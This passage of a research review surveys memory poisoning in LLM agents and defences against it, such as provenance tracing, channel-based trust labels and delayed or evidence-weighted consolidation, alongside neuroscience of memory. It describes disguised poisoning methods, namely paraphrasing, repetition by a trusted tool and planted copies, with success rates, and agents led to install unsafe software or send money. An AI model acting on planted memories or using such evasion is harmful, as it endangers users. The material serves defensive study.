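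Keeping hedges is easy and worth doing, but how much it helps depends on the model that reads the note. Without a tag, four of the five models granted as many requests from the verbatim store as from Mem0, even though the verbatim store kept the user's exact words. Keeping hedges also doesn't protect against a confident lie. Kwon tried four invented endorsements, such as "Verified by IT", and all five models granted 83 percent of requests each time.

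### Storing evidence and claims separately

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a more thorough approach in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. Their system, MemIR, stores different kinds of information in different kinds of record. They based it on the source monitoring theory of Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay. MemIR works in three steps.

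The software divides a conversation into pages and cuts each page into spans, which are passages of the original wording. A language model picks out names, times and topics to help with searching. It then writes claims, which are the only records the system treats as facts. Every claim must cite at least one span that supports it.

In the second step, MemIR searches for matching words and for similar meanings, and a record scores higher the nearer it is to the top of each list of results. If a span, name or topic matches, the software follows its links to the claims it belongs to and adds its score to theirs, rather than sending it to the model on its own. It discards any that belong to no claim.

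Finally, a language model selects a few claims and marks each as direct or supporting evidence. The answering model receives these claims with their spans and times, and has instructions to report when the evidence is insufficient. In one example, a user plans something for 3 pm and later moves it to 4 pm. MemIR finds both times, selects 4 pm as the answer and keeps 3 pm as background.

Jin and colleagues tested MemIR on two sets of questions about long conversations. On BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions, it scored an average of 48.3 out of 100, against 40.7 for the next best system. Its lead was larger for resolving contradictions (32.3, against 20.6 for the runner-up) and for declining to answer when the conversation did not contain the answer (37.5, against 25). A language model graded the answers to the other set, LoCoMo. MemIR scored a few points higher than the other systems on most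 types of question there, but on questions that required combining several facts it scored 70.2, while a system called Nemori scored 74.8.

Jin and colleagues also removed parts of MemIR one at a time. Without claims, the model had to work out the facts from loose passages, and a passage on the right topic could be mistaken for evidence. Without names, times and topics, the model had more trouble telling people and dates apart. Letting passages bypass the claims, or separating claims from their evidence, also weakened the link between a fact and its source. They conclude that all four parts contribute. But the language model mattered at least as much. With the small open model Qwen3-14B, the score for declining to answer fell from 37.5 to 15.

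None of these experiments planted false information, so they show that MemIR keeps track of a conversation but don't test whether it resists hearsay. Requiring a supporting span would not by itself keep out the forum post, because MemIR could store "Version X is safe" as a claim and accurately cite the post as evidence. The citation would allow the answering model to detect that the only evidence is a stranger's opinion, but Kwon's results suggest that many models would not do so.

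### Rules outside the model

Other designs let the model read the note but use separate software, rather than the model's own judgment, to decide which actions the note can justify. In the forum example, the agent could tell the user about the recommendation, but the software would block it from running the installation command based on that recommendation.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, trace where each note came from, including notes that the agent wrote itself. When the agent writes a note, the software signs it and records its parents, which are the earlier notes and documents the agent had in view. Each parent gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new note. Trust is a number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (outside content), and a new note c takes the worst value among its influential parents p:

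trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here w is the weight and τ is a threshold that the developer sets. A summary of a web page therefore counts as outside content, and so does a summary of that summary. Before a sensitive action, such as sending money or running code, the software checks the notes that the action relies on. It can block the action, ask the user, or replace a suspicious detail with one from a trusted source, such as the payee named on a genuine bill.

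A system that only checked signatures stopped one of three simulated attacks, because the agent had properly signed the harmful notes in the other two. MemLineage stopped all three. These tests were scripted and had a fixed outcome, so they mainly confirm that the software follows its own rule. In trials with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without protection and in none with it. That is encouraging, but with so few runs, the true rate with protection could be as high as 16 percent.

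Tracing individual details also makes the rule less disruptive. Ouyang and Hou created 13 legitimate tasks that involved both trusted and untrusted text. A cruder rule that blocked every sensitive action whenever untrusted text was present prevented all 13. MemLineage allowed nine and still rejected every value the attacker had supplied.

The weakest part of this method is how it weights each parent's influence. If every note in view counts as a full parent, the label always carries over, but harmless notes get it too. A language model can judge influence more finely, but its estimates may shrink with each rewriting. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30 percent lower than the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22, so software with a threshold of 0.3 ignores it, finds no influential parent and treats the note as trusted. The software also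 treats a note as trusted if the agent fails to record any parent for it. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it would also block an email that the user had directly asked the agent to remember to send.

Long summaries create a related problem because they mix many sources. LinEra, a system described by Lin and colleagues, deletes everything derived from a deleted source. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1 percent of the conversation removed 73 percent of its derived memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, the loss was 3.8 percent. A web page's "untrusted" label would presumably spread to derived memories in the same way, so shorter notes with fewer sources would make this kind of rule less disruptive.

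### Fixing authority when the note is written

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that software should not infer trust from a note's wording or from links that an attacker can break. An attacker can get the agent to paraphrase a claim, get a trusted tool to repeat it, or plant several copies that seem to confirm each other. Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each item by the channel it arrived through and keeps anything derived from untrusted content untrusted. An action that depends on an untrusted detail, such as an account number, needs support from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action.

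Louck compared this with other defences on eight models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through when the attack was direct and when it used one of these three disguises.

| What the defence relies on | Direct attack (%) | Disguised attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84 | 68 |
| How trustworthy the text seems | 0 | 68 |
| Recorded links between notes | 0 | 47 |
| Original channel (TMA-NM) | 0 | 0 |

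All four allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support. TMA-NM also worked with Mem0, because it kept its labels in a separate record that Mem0 could not rewrite. In the Mem0 tests, attacks succeeded in half the runs with unprotected agents and in none with TMA-NM.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MemLineage. Louck's version of a link-based defence trusts notes whose origin it cannot establish. Ouyang and Hou's main tests counted every retrieved note as a parent, which leaves less room for that error. When Louck tried a version that distrusted notes of unknown origin, paraphrasing stopped working as an attack, but repetition by a trusted tool still succeeded 74 percent of the time. That version also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

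Xu and colleagues, who studied how summaries turn web text into the user's own instructions, got a similar result with a rule of their own that ignores phrases such as "user-confirmed" in a note and checks whether the software recorded an actual confirmation. The rule blocked every unauthorised high-risk action. A filter that looked for suspicious wording reduced successful attacks from 93 to 20 percent on one set of tests, but it also blocked half the legitimate actions, and it had no effect on another set with better-disguised attacks.

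A rule of this kind is much more reliable than a label that the model may ignore, but it depends on the label being right. If an attacker compromises a trusted tool, or a saved web page loses its label, as can happen in OpenClaw, the rule will enforce the wrong label just as strictly.

The rules also cover only actions. Louck found that false memories continued to bias the agents' answers under every defence, including TMA-NM. The software could refuse to install version X while the agent still told the user it was safe, and the user might then install it by hand. Designers could rank untrusted notes lower in searches, but Lin and colleagues cite work by Karunanidhi in which stronger penalties could also exclude true information from untrusted sources. For ordinary answers, the agent still depends on the model to identify where a claim came from and include that in the answer.

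## Does waiting before storing something make memory more reliable?

Waiting does not by itself make a memory more accurate. It helps an agent if evidence about a claim arrives before the agent stores the claim, or if the agent rewrites its notes less often because of the wait. Human brains take a long time to consolidate memories, but probably not to check whether they are true.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

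In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as HM, could hardly form new memories of events afterwards. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact.

Experiments on rats found a similar pattern. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience later performed at chance on a test of it, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better. The older memories had had more time to fade before the damage, so something must have made them less dependent on the hippocampus in the meantime.

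McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores the details of an event. It then reactivates the memory many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, whose connections change slightly each time. Eventually the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus. This process can be very slow, since in some severe cases of amnesia the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

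Their explanation for the slowness came from artificial neural networks. A network can find the structure that many examples share if it learns a little from each one, with new examples mixed in among old ones. If it learns a new example too fast, it can damage what it already knows. A network trained intensively on penguins, for instance, might lose what it had learned about birds that fly. On this account, slow learning protects old knowledge from new experience, but it doesn't test whether the new experience was accurate.

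### Which memories should the neocortex learn?

According to the standard theory of consolidation, memories eventually move to the neocortex in full, though some other theories hold that certain details always depend on the hippocampus. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, argued that full transfer would often do harm. Their mathematical model has a "teacher" that represents the environment, a "notebook" that represents the hippocampus and a "student" that represents the neocortex. Each experience consists of an input x and an output y:

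y = w̄x + ε

Here w̄ is the true relationship between input and output, and ε is random noise. The notebook stores the examples and replays them to the student, which gradually learns its own weights w and predicts the output as wx.

The student could aim to minimise its squared error, (y − wx)², on past examples or on future ones. If the environment has no noise, more replay helps with both. With some noise, replay improves predictions of future examples at first, but then the student starts to learn accidental features of the stored examples and its predictions get worse. If there is much more noise than signal, any replay can make predictions worse. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain stops consolidating a relationship when more replay would make predictions worse, and leaves the remaining detail in the hippocampus.

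In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. She should consolidate the fact that strawberries taste sweet, because it will help her in future. She might remember, as part of the day, that her father's shirt was the same colour as the strawberries, but she should not learn this as a rule because it was a coincidence.

This kind of selection could filter out some misinformation. Sun and colleagues predict that frequent misinformation should consolidate less than rare information from a wise source, but acknowledge that this would fail if the brain treats frequency as a sign of predictability. Consistent falsehoods are harder to filter out. One way to determine when the model should stop consolidating is to set aside some stored examples and measure how well the student predicts them. If all the examples came from the same misinformed source, the ones set aside would contain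 the same error, and the test would miss it. For example, ten forum posts that all call version X of a library safe are consistent with one another even if it is unsafe.

The theory also lacks direct tests. It can explain the different patterns of amnesia that researchers have found, but only with assumptions about how predictable the material in each experiment was.

### Sleep and false memories

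Psychologists often study consolidation by comparing memory after a period of sleep with memory after an equal period awake. To measure false memory, many use the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, in which people study lists of related words such as "nurse", "hospital" and "sick". Later, people often remember "doctor", which was not on the list.

Sleep could make "doctor" easier to recall as well if it strengthens what the words have in common, or easier to reject if it preserves the exact words. The evidence is mixed. A meta-analysis by Newbury and Monaghan (2018), *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?*, found no overall effect of sleep on either true or false memories. Sleep's effect depended on the length of the lists and was larger when people had to recall words than when they only had to recognise them.

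Conte, Malloggi and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep and False Memory Production*, found a similar difference between recall and recognition tests. Sleep increased false recall, but only for lists on which participants had not already been tested, and it did not increase false recognition. The study had only 18 people in the recall group and 20 in the recognition group.

The best evidence comes from *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory* (Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment planned and registered in advance. Its 488 participants studied 20 lists of eight words. Some recalled the words immediately, in the morning or the evening, and others 12 hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake. The table gives the average number of words each group wrote down.

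| Type of word | Immediately, morning | Immediately, evening | After 12 hours with sleep | After 12 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the lists (out of 160) | 21.2 | 24.4 | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| Missing theme words, such as "doctor" (out of 20) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Other wrong words | 4.7 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 10.1 |

People who had slept recalled more of the real words than people who had stayed awake, and fewer wrong words other than the theme words. The two groups recalled nearly the same number of theme words. This small difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045) only after Mak and colleagues adjusted for the other wrong words, as they had planned. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, but the approximation they used tends to favour that result.

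The table also shows that accuracy was lower after 12 hours, whether or not people had slept. Going by the group averages, about 25 percent of the words people wrote down immediately were wrong. After 12 hours, the share rose to 35 percent for those who had slept and 48 percent for those who had not, so sleep seems to have limited the loss. People forgot many of the real words but still produced about as many false theme words.

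### What an agent can gain from a delay

An agent's notes do not change overnight unless its software changes them. If an agent reads on Monday that version X of a library is safe and learns nothing more about it, the claim has no better support on Friday. But during those four days, someone might publish a security warning, the user might correct an earlier remark, or the agent might try the library on a test machine. A delay is useful if the agent can receive such evidence and connect it to the pending note.

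Waiting can also cause problems. If the user mentions that the company's server cannot run anything newer than version W, the agent needs that fact in the next session and can't spend a week checking it first. The original log may disappear before anyone compares it with the note. In people, an unreliable claim can even become more persuasive over time, which is known as the sleeper effect.

### Testing a lesson before keeping it

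StepLearn lets an agent use a new lesson immediately but delays storing it in long-term memory. Zhao, Li and colleagues designed it for agents that attempt many similar tasks, and they call each attempt an episode (*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, 2026).

After each action, the software checks for an informative result, such as a new page, an error or two steps in a row without progress. If it finds one, a small language model may write a lesson that states when it applies, what to do, and what the agent should then observe. In one recorded case, an agent looking for a user's past orders on a shopping website clicked the "My Account" link. The lesson was to click this link to reach the account area. It listed a change in the web address and progress towards the agent's goal as the expected results, and an error message as evidence against the lesson.

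The software makes two copies of the lesson. The agent can use one from its next step, but the software deletes that copy when the episode ends. The other copy becomes a candidate memory, which the agent can't see. In later episodes, the software looks for situations where a candidate applies. It waits for the agent to choose an action, records the candidate's prediction before the action happens, and compares the prediction with the result. The comparison follows fixed rules, so no language model has to judge whether the lesson was right.

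Evidence from the episode that produced a lesson doesn't count towards its promotion, and each later episode can give only one clear verdict. If n is the number of episodes with a clear verdict and n⁺ is the number that support the lesson, the software promotes the lesson when

n⁺ ≥ m and n⁺ ≥ ρn

Zhao and colleagues set m to 2 and ρ to 0.67. A lesson with two successes in two episodes passes, because 2 is more than 0.67 × 2 = 1.34. With two successes in three episodes, it narrowly fails, because 2 is less than 0.67 × 3 = 2.01. With three in four, it passes again, because 3 is more than 0.67 × 4 = 2.68.

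The order of the results can matter because the software applies the rule as the evidence comes in. A lesson that succeeds twice and then fails may enter long-term memory before the failure, while one that succeeds, fails and succeeds again must keep waiting, even though both have two successes and one failure. The software continues to monitor lessons after they enter long-term memory and can withdraw those that turn out badly.

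Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 tasks on realistic websites and 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, with five attempts per task. The strongest competitor was EvoTest, which revises an agent's set-up after each episode. They also removed parts of StepLearn to see how much each contributed. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Version | GPT-5-mini, websites | GPT-5-mini, household | Qwen3.5-35B, websites | Qwen3.5-35B, household |
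|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 46.5 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| EvoTest | 55.6 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 83.9 |
| StepLearn | 59.9 | 84.0 | 57.8 | 88.1 |
| StepLearn, lessons written only after the episode | 56.6 | 81.6 | 49.8 | 86.9 |
| StepLearn, no use of lessons in the same episode | 56.8 | 81.8 | 51.2 | 87.2 |
| StepLearn, no removal of unhelpful lessons | 57.0 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 84.2 |

StepLearn did best in all four settings, but none of these comparisons shows whether the delay helped. Showing that would require a version that promoted every lesson immediately, without testing it, and Zhao and colleagues did not report one. They did find that when the agent had to wait and could not use new lessons in the same episode, its success rate fell by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points.

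Continued monitoring also seems to matter. Without it, GPT-5-mini's success rate on the household tasks fell from 81.3 percent in the fourth round to 67.9 percent in the fifth. So some lessons probably did harm despite passing the initial test.

One reason may be that a lesson can make a correct prediction without being good advice. Clicking a link usually changes the web address, whether or not it was the right link. The software also matches candidate lessons to actions by the general situation and the type of action, so a click on some other link could apparently count as evidence for a lesson. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether following a lesson improves results.

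The same weakness would affect the forum's advice about version X. An agent could turn it into the lesson "install version X" and predict that the installation will finish without an error. Two successful installations would confirm the prediction, even if the library had a serious security flaw. To catch the flaw, the agent would need to make a prediction that depends on security, such as that version X does not appear on a list of known vulnerabilities.

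Many memories do not predict the result of any action. *MRMS* (Li and Shi-Nash, 2026) proposes a more general design, in which an agent quickly records that someone said something but treats the claim as a lasting fact only if repeated evidence and the claim's usefulness justify the risk. Until then, the agent can mark the claim "provisional". That status would suit the remark about the company's server, which the agent could use cautiously right away. But repetition is good evidence only if the sources are independent.

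### Waiting for a week, or for something striking

Other designs borrow the timing or selectivity of human memory without adding a test. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) describe a system that summarises selected events and then makes each summary wait before the agent can retrieve it. They based this on a finding that some memory traces in the brain form immediately but stay "silent" for days. The strength of a summary after t hours is

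A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 168)/48))

A new summary has a strength of about 0.03. Its strength reaches 0.5 after a week (168 hours), when the agent can first retrieve it, and 0.97 after two weeks. If the agent had summarised the forum post, the summary would have a strength of only 0.18 when the user asked about the library four days later. But the delay wouldn't protect the user, because the agent can retrieve the original record throughout the wait.

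Time is the only variable in the formula, so a false summary gains strength as fast as a true one. Kerestecioglu and colleagues write that their long-term store collects only verified, stable knowledge, but a week without incident does not verify a memory. Other parts of the system offer some protection. For example, it gives less weight to sources with little authority and can revise a memory when it detects a contradiction. The week-long delay is untested because the researchers' benchmarks did not involve repeated retrieval over several weeks.

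The system scores each event on qualities such as recency, frequency and surprise, and by default summarises the top 20 percent. This quota applies however weak the evidence is, so if an agent spent a day reading only rumours, a fifth of them could still be summarised.

*CraniMem* (Mody, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also selects memories by how striking and relevant they are. The system first discards material that has little to do with the agent's current goal. A language model then rates each remaining item from 0 to 1 for importance, surprise and emotion, and the average becomes the item's base score. Periodically, the system raises the scores of items that involve frequently mentioned people or things, or that the agent has often used, and moves items with scores above a threshold into long-term memory.

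Suppose a post warns that every version of the library except X contains a virus. The model might give it 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for surprise and 0.7 for emotion, for a base score of 0.8. If other posts repeat the warning, the score rises further. Because none of the ratings measures whether the claim is true, a false alarm could easily outscore a dull but accurate release note.

CraniMem resisted irrelevant text well in a small test with 100 questions. Using the model Qwen2.5-7B, its score for answer accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.323 to 0.312 when the researchers added distracting material. The score for the memory product Mem0 fell from 0.234 to 0.198. However, the added material was off-topic rather than false, and a relevance filter should be much better at removing off-topic text than false text. Mody and colleagues also did not test CraniMem without its delay. CraniMem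 was slow, averaging 112 seconds per turn with distractions, compared with 10 for Mem0.

### Rewriting can damage accurate notes

Consolidation can create false memories even when everything the agent learned was correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026; not the MissClaw team) studied agents that turn records of past tasks into general lessons and keep revising them.

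In their clearest experiment, the researchers used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had already solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and attempt the same puzzles again. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in a single pass, it still solved all of them after 50 rounds. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6 percent by the tenth round. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives a similar figure, 54 percent, as the failure rate.

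The fall from 100 percent somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, perhaps sometimes by luck. They also ran a larger test with 33 puzzles, repeated ten times. The model solved 58.5 percent of the puzzles per attempt without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 percent after ten. The drop from the first round to the tenth is convincing because both measurements used memory and the same puzzles.

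Four other models had a similar problem when they could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows their accuracy on new puzzles.

| Model | No memory (%) | Best result with memory (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The best result in a series of measurements is usually partly luck, so comparing the first and last columns is fairer. By the last column, memory had made two models worse, left one unchanged and raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by eight points. Zhang and colleagues say that every model fell to its starting level or below, but Sonnet did not.

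The models sometimes combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. When they saw only one kind of puzzle, their lessons fitted the examples too closely and failed on simple variations. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure made the agent more likely to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting it improved the agent's results. Each of these errors would count as false promotion, although no one had told the agent anything false.

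To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Edit its earlier notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the original records, with no consolidation | 76.6 |

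Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing notes in place is the most harmful step, but the table gives at least as much reason to blame the influence of earlier notes. Preventing edits and deletions raised accuracy by seven points, and hiding the earlier notes as well raised it by another 20. A model that reads its own mistaken summary before writing the next one may repeat the mistake, even if it can't change the old text.

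Original records were also hard to beat on other tasks. In the household simulation, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 percent of the time without memory and 90 percent with all the original records in its context. With lessons distilled from the same records, it succeeded between 58 and 85 percent of the time, depending on the method. Distilled lessons did better in a few cases. On a set of everyday app tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 74 percent of the time with lessons from one method and 70 percent with the best set of original records.

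Kerestecioglu and colleagues found the same danger in a test of memory for personal conversations. Their system answered 78.4 percent of questions correctly with the original messages and 76.8 percent after removing near-duplicates, a difference that could be due to chance. When it merged similar messages into summaries, accuracy fell to 48.4 percent because the summaries had lost details needed to answer the questions.

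These results provide the best case for delay, because an agent that consolidates less often has fewer chances to introduce an error and build on it. Waiting does not reveal which claims are true. A working agent cannot wait until it has seen everything, as in the single-pass experiment, but it could periodically write new notes from its original records instead of revising the old notes. This would also be closer to the process McClelland and colleagues described, in which the hippocampus reactivates memories of the events themselves. The agent would have to keep its raw log, and rereading the log would take more computation as it grew.

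### Background consolidation in products

ChatGPT's background review of past chats can catch some outdated claims. Suppose a user says that a deadline is in June and mentions a week later that it has moved to September. A process that reviews both chats together can keep the September date and drop the June one. But it can't discover that a software library is insecure unless there is evidence of this in the chats it reviews.

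OpenClaw's newer design protects against the forum post mainly by labeling its source, however long the post has been in the daily notes. If the label is missing, a delay gives the developers or the user more time to notice the mistake, provided they check.

Claude now saves topics during the conversation instead of writing a daily overview. This makes new information available sooner, but Claude may save a remark before the user can correct it. A daily overview has its own risk, since the software could rewrite it hundreds of times a year. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the overview will stay more accurate if the software writes each version from the original chats instead of the previous day's summary.

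## How much evidence should a memory need before it is stored as fact?

How much evidence a memory needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a false memory would do far more harm than a missing one, the agent should be nearly certain of a claim before storing it as fact. Decision theory expresses this as a simple threshold. Estimating how likely a claim is to be true is harder, and current memory software does it badly, partly because it has trouble distinguishing independent evidence from repetition.

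### A threshold for storing a claim

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, c_f the cost of storing it if it is false, and c_m the cost of leaving it out if it is true. Storing the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_f, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pc_m. Storing it is therefore the better choice when

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If storing a false memory is as harmful as leaving out a true one, the agent should store any claim that is more likely true than false. If storing a false memory is nine times as harmful, the claim must be more than nine times as likely to be true as false, which means a probability above 0.90.

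Suppose an agent starts with even odds that version X of a library is safe, and forum members are four times as likely to call a version safe when it is safe as when it is not. Each independent report that version X is safe then multiplies the odds by four.

| Evidence | Odds that X is safe | Probability | Above 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | No |
| One report | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | No |
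| Two independent reports | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Five copies of one report | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | No |
| Five copies, mistaken for independent reports | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | Yes |

The copies add no evidence because someone who repeats a post would do so whether or not the library was safe. Many comments provide more evidence than a copy but less than a fresh report. For example, a second commenter might have read the first post and then run a quick test. That comment would have to multiply the odds by more than 2.25 to reach the threshold.

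The starting probability matters too. If only one in five such recommendations were sound, two independent reports would raise the probability to 0.80, and the agent would need a third. A fixed rule, such as StepLearn's requirement of at least two confirming episodes, cannot adjust for the starting probability or for how serious a mistake would be.

### What the mistakes cost

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, gave each of three models a correct memory, a distorted one or none, then asked questions that depended on the memory. Distorted memories raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and missing ones by 93 to 99.5 points.

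If we count only failed answers, the two mistakes are about equally bad, which would put the threshold near 0.50. A stricter threshold needs another reason. For example, a confident wrong answer might lead the user to install an insecure library, while a missing answer would only lead them to look it up.

The harm from a false memory also depends on how the agent later uses it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent might reasonably use the address for printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. If 0.72 is an accurate probability, the odds that the address is correct are about 2.6 to 1, so using it without checking makes sense only if a wrong delivery is less than 2.6 times as bad as needlessly holding back a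 correct one.

Designers have to set the threshold for storing a claim as fact before they know how the agent will use it. They could assume the worst case and store very little, or they could store each claim with its probability and source and leave part of the decision for later.

### Where the odds come from

The factor of four in the forum example is invented, and a real agent would have to estimate it. Singh (2026) tested a memory system called Nous that works much like the arithmetic above in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* For each attribute, such as a person's employer, Nous stores a probability for every possible value and updates the probabilities with each new statement.

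On questions about ordinary conversations, this updating method did no better than always keeping the newest statement. People in those conversations rarely contradicted themselves, and the software treated every statement as equally reliable. In a simulation where statements did conflict, the method got 67 percent of the current values right when it treated all statements as equally reliable, and 100 percent when it used accurate reliabilities. Always keeping the newest value got about 74 percent right in both cases.

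Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "I think" counted for less than "confirmed". Nous found the current value every time in four realistic kinds of scenario, but it was always wrong in a fifth, where the true statement was hesitant and the false one confident. The model gave Singh's confident false statements an average reliability of 0.96, so an attacker can exploit this weakness by writing confidently.

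Singh capped a statement's reliability according to the channel it came through. With a cap of 0.2, fifty false reports never overturned a belief based on four trusted ones, whereas counting reports failed every time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if there are only two possible values, a report with a reliability of 0.2 multiplies the odds of its claim by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and so counts as evidence against it. Fifty false reports would therefore make the system more confident in the truth.

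The same arithmetic explains the weaknesses Singh found. The protection fails once a channel's reliability rises above about 0.55, because each repeated report then adds a little support and the system does not check whether the reports are copies. True corrections from a distrusted channel also count for too little. When Singh sent them through a channel with reliability 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent.

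### When is evidence independent?

People give a claim more weight when they hear it repeatedly, even from one source. Detecting copied text would solve only part of this problem for agents, because agents that read different sources can still make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors and used the average, φ, to estimate how many independent votes k judges are worth:

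n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine models as judges and an average correlation of 0.391, n is 9/4.128, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Nine unanimous votes would therefore barely pass the 0.90 threshold.

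The result may be worse than usual because Kohli deliberately included many sentences people had also disagreed about. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the best available. But where models share training data and tendencies, asking several of them whether a forum post is right should still be no substitute for a second source of evidence.

CAMA, a system for teams of agents with a shared memory, tries to count sources instead of memories (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Memory Majority*). When the memories relevant to a question conflict, CAMA estimates which ones rest on the same evidence and groups them. It then averages the support within each group instead of adding it up, so a source doesn't gain weight by being copied. If there seems to be too little independent evidence, CAMA can search again or trace a memory back to the one it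 came from.

In one test where copied memories outnumbered the evidence for the correct answer, CAMA recovered that answer in 71.2 percent of cases, compared with 33.5 percent for a majority vote. It still reached 63.4 percent when it couldn't use recorded links between memories to group them. However, CAMA works when the agent answers a question, after any false memories have already been stored.

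### Promote, reject or review

GovMem, which Qi, Xu and Li (2026) present in *When Not to Write Memory*, applies similar reasoning to the lessons that agents propose after completing tasks, before those lessons are stored. It first combines similar observations into one candidate memory, then groups them by shared origin, such as the same prompt, tool or earlier event, so that related observations do not count as independent evidence. Next, it looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies, since a lesson about one version of a program may be wrong for another. Finally, it promotes the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

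The main test used 120 candidates from the researchers' own project, taken from 79 records of agents' work and some reports. Human annotators judged 67 of them safe to promote automatically. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Qi and colleagues report.

| Rule | Safe memories promoted | Unsafe memories promoted | Unsafe share of promotions (%) | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
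| Count repetitions | 67 | 53 | 44.2 | 0 |
| Count sources and check scope | 66 | 39 | 37.1 | 5 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge | 65 | 7 | 9.7 | 45 |
| Review everything without independent support | 59 | 2 | 3.3 | 59 |
| GovMem | 30 | 1 | 3.2 | 83 |

GovMem reduced false promotion to 3.2 percent, compared with 37.1 percent for counting sources, but it sent 69 percent of the candidates to a person for review. A simpler rule, under which a person reviews every candidate that lacks independent support, did nearly as well on false promotion. It required 24 fewer reviews and promoted almost twice as many safe memories.

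Suppose a false memory does nine times as much harm as a missing one, and reviewers are always right. Those 24 extra reviews are then worthwhile only if the burden of each is less than about three-eighths of the harm from a missing memory. This also assumes that the difference of one unsafe memory was not due to chance. Among the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues set aside for a final check, GovMem's false promotion rate was 11.1 percent, with an interval from 0 to 37.5 percent.

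The test does support checking where evidence came from. In a subset of 83 candidates, 15 percent of those with independent support were unsafe to promote, compared with all 22 whose support was copied, untrustworthy, of unknown origin or produced by a shared prompt.

Qi and colleagues got a much worse result with records from two public coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They selected 133 candidates for human review, including 72 that GovMem had promoted and 11 that had passed an additional automatic check. The reviewers rejected 114, left 19 undecided and found none safe to promote automatically. The evidence for the 11 was material such as standard messages from testing software, lists of files and the agent's own account of what it was trying to do.

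The zero does not mean these agents never learned anything worth keeping, because the researchers chose candidates that were suspicious or likely to matter. The two reviewers also agreed on only 59 percent of the initial labels, mostly because they differed over whether to reject a candidate or leave it for review. But no candidate got a "yes" from both reviewers, which is a bad sign for automatic promotion.

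### Copies in different words

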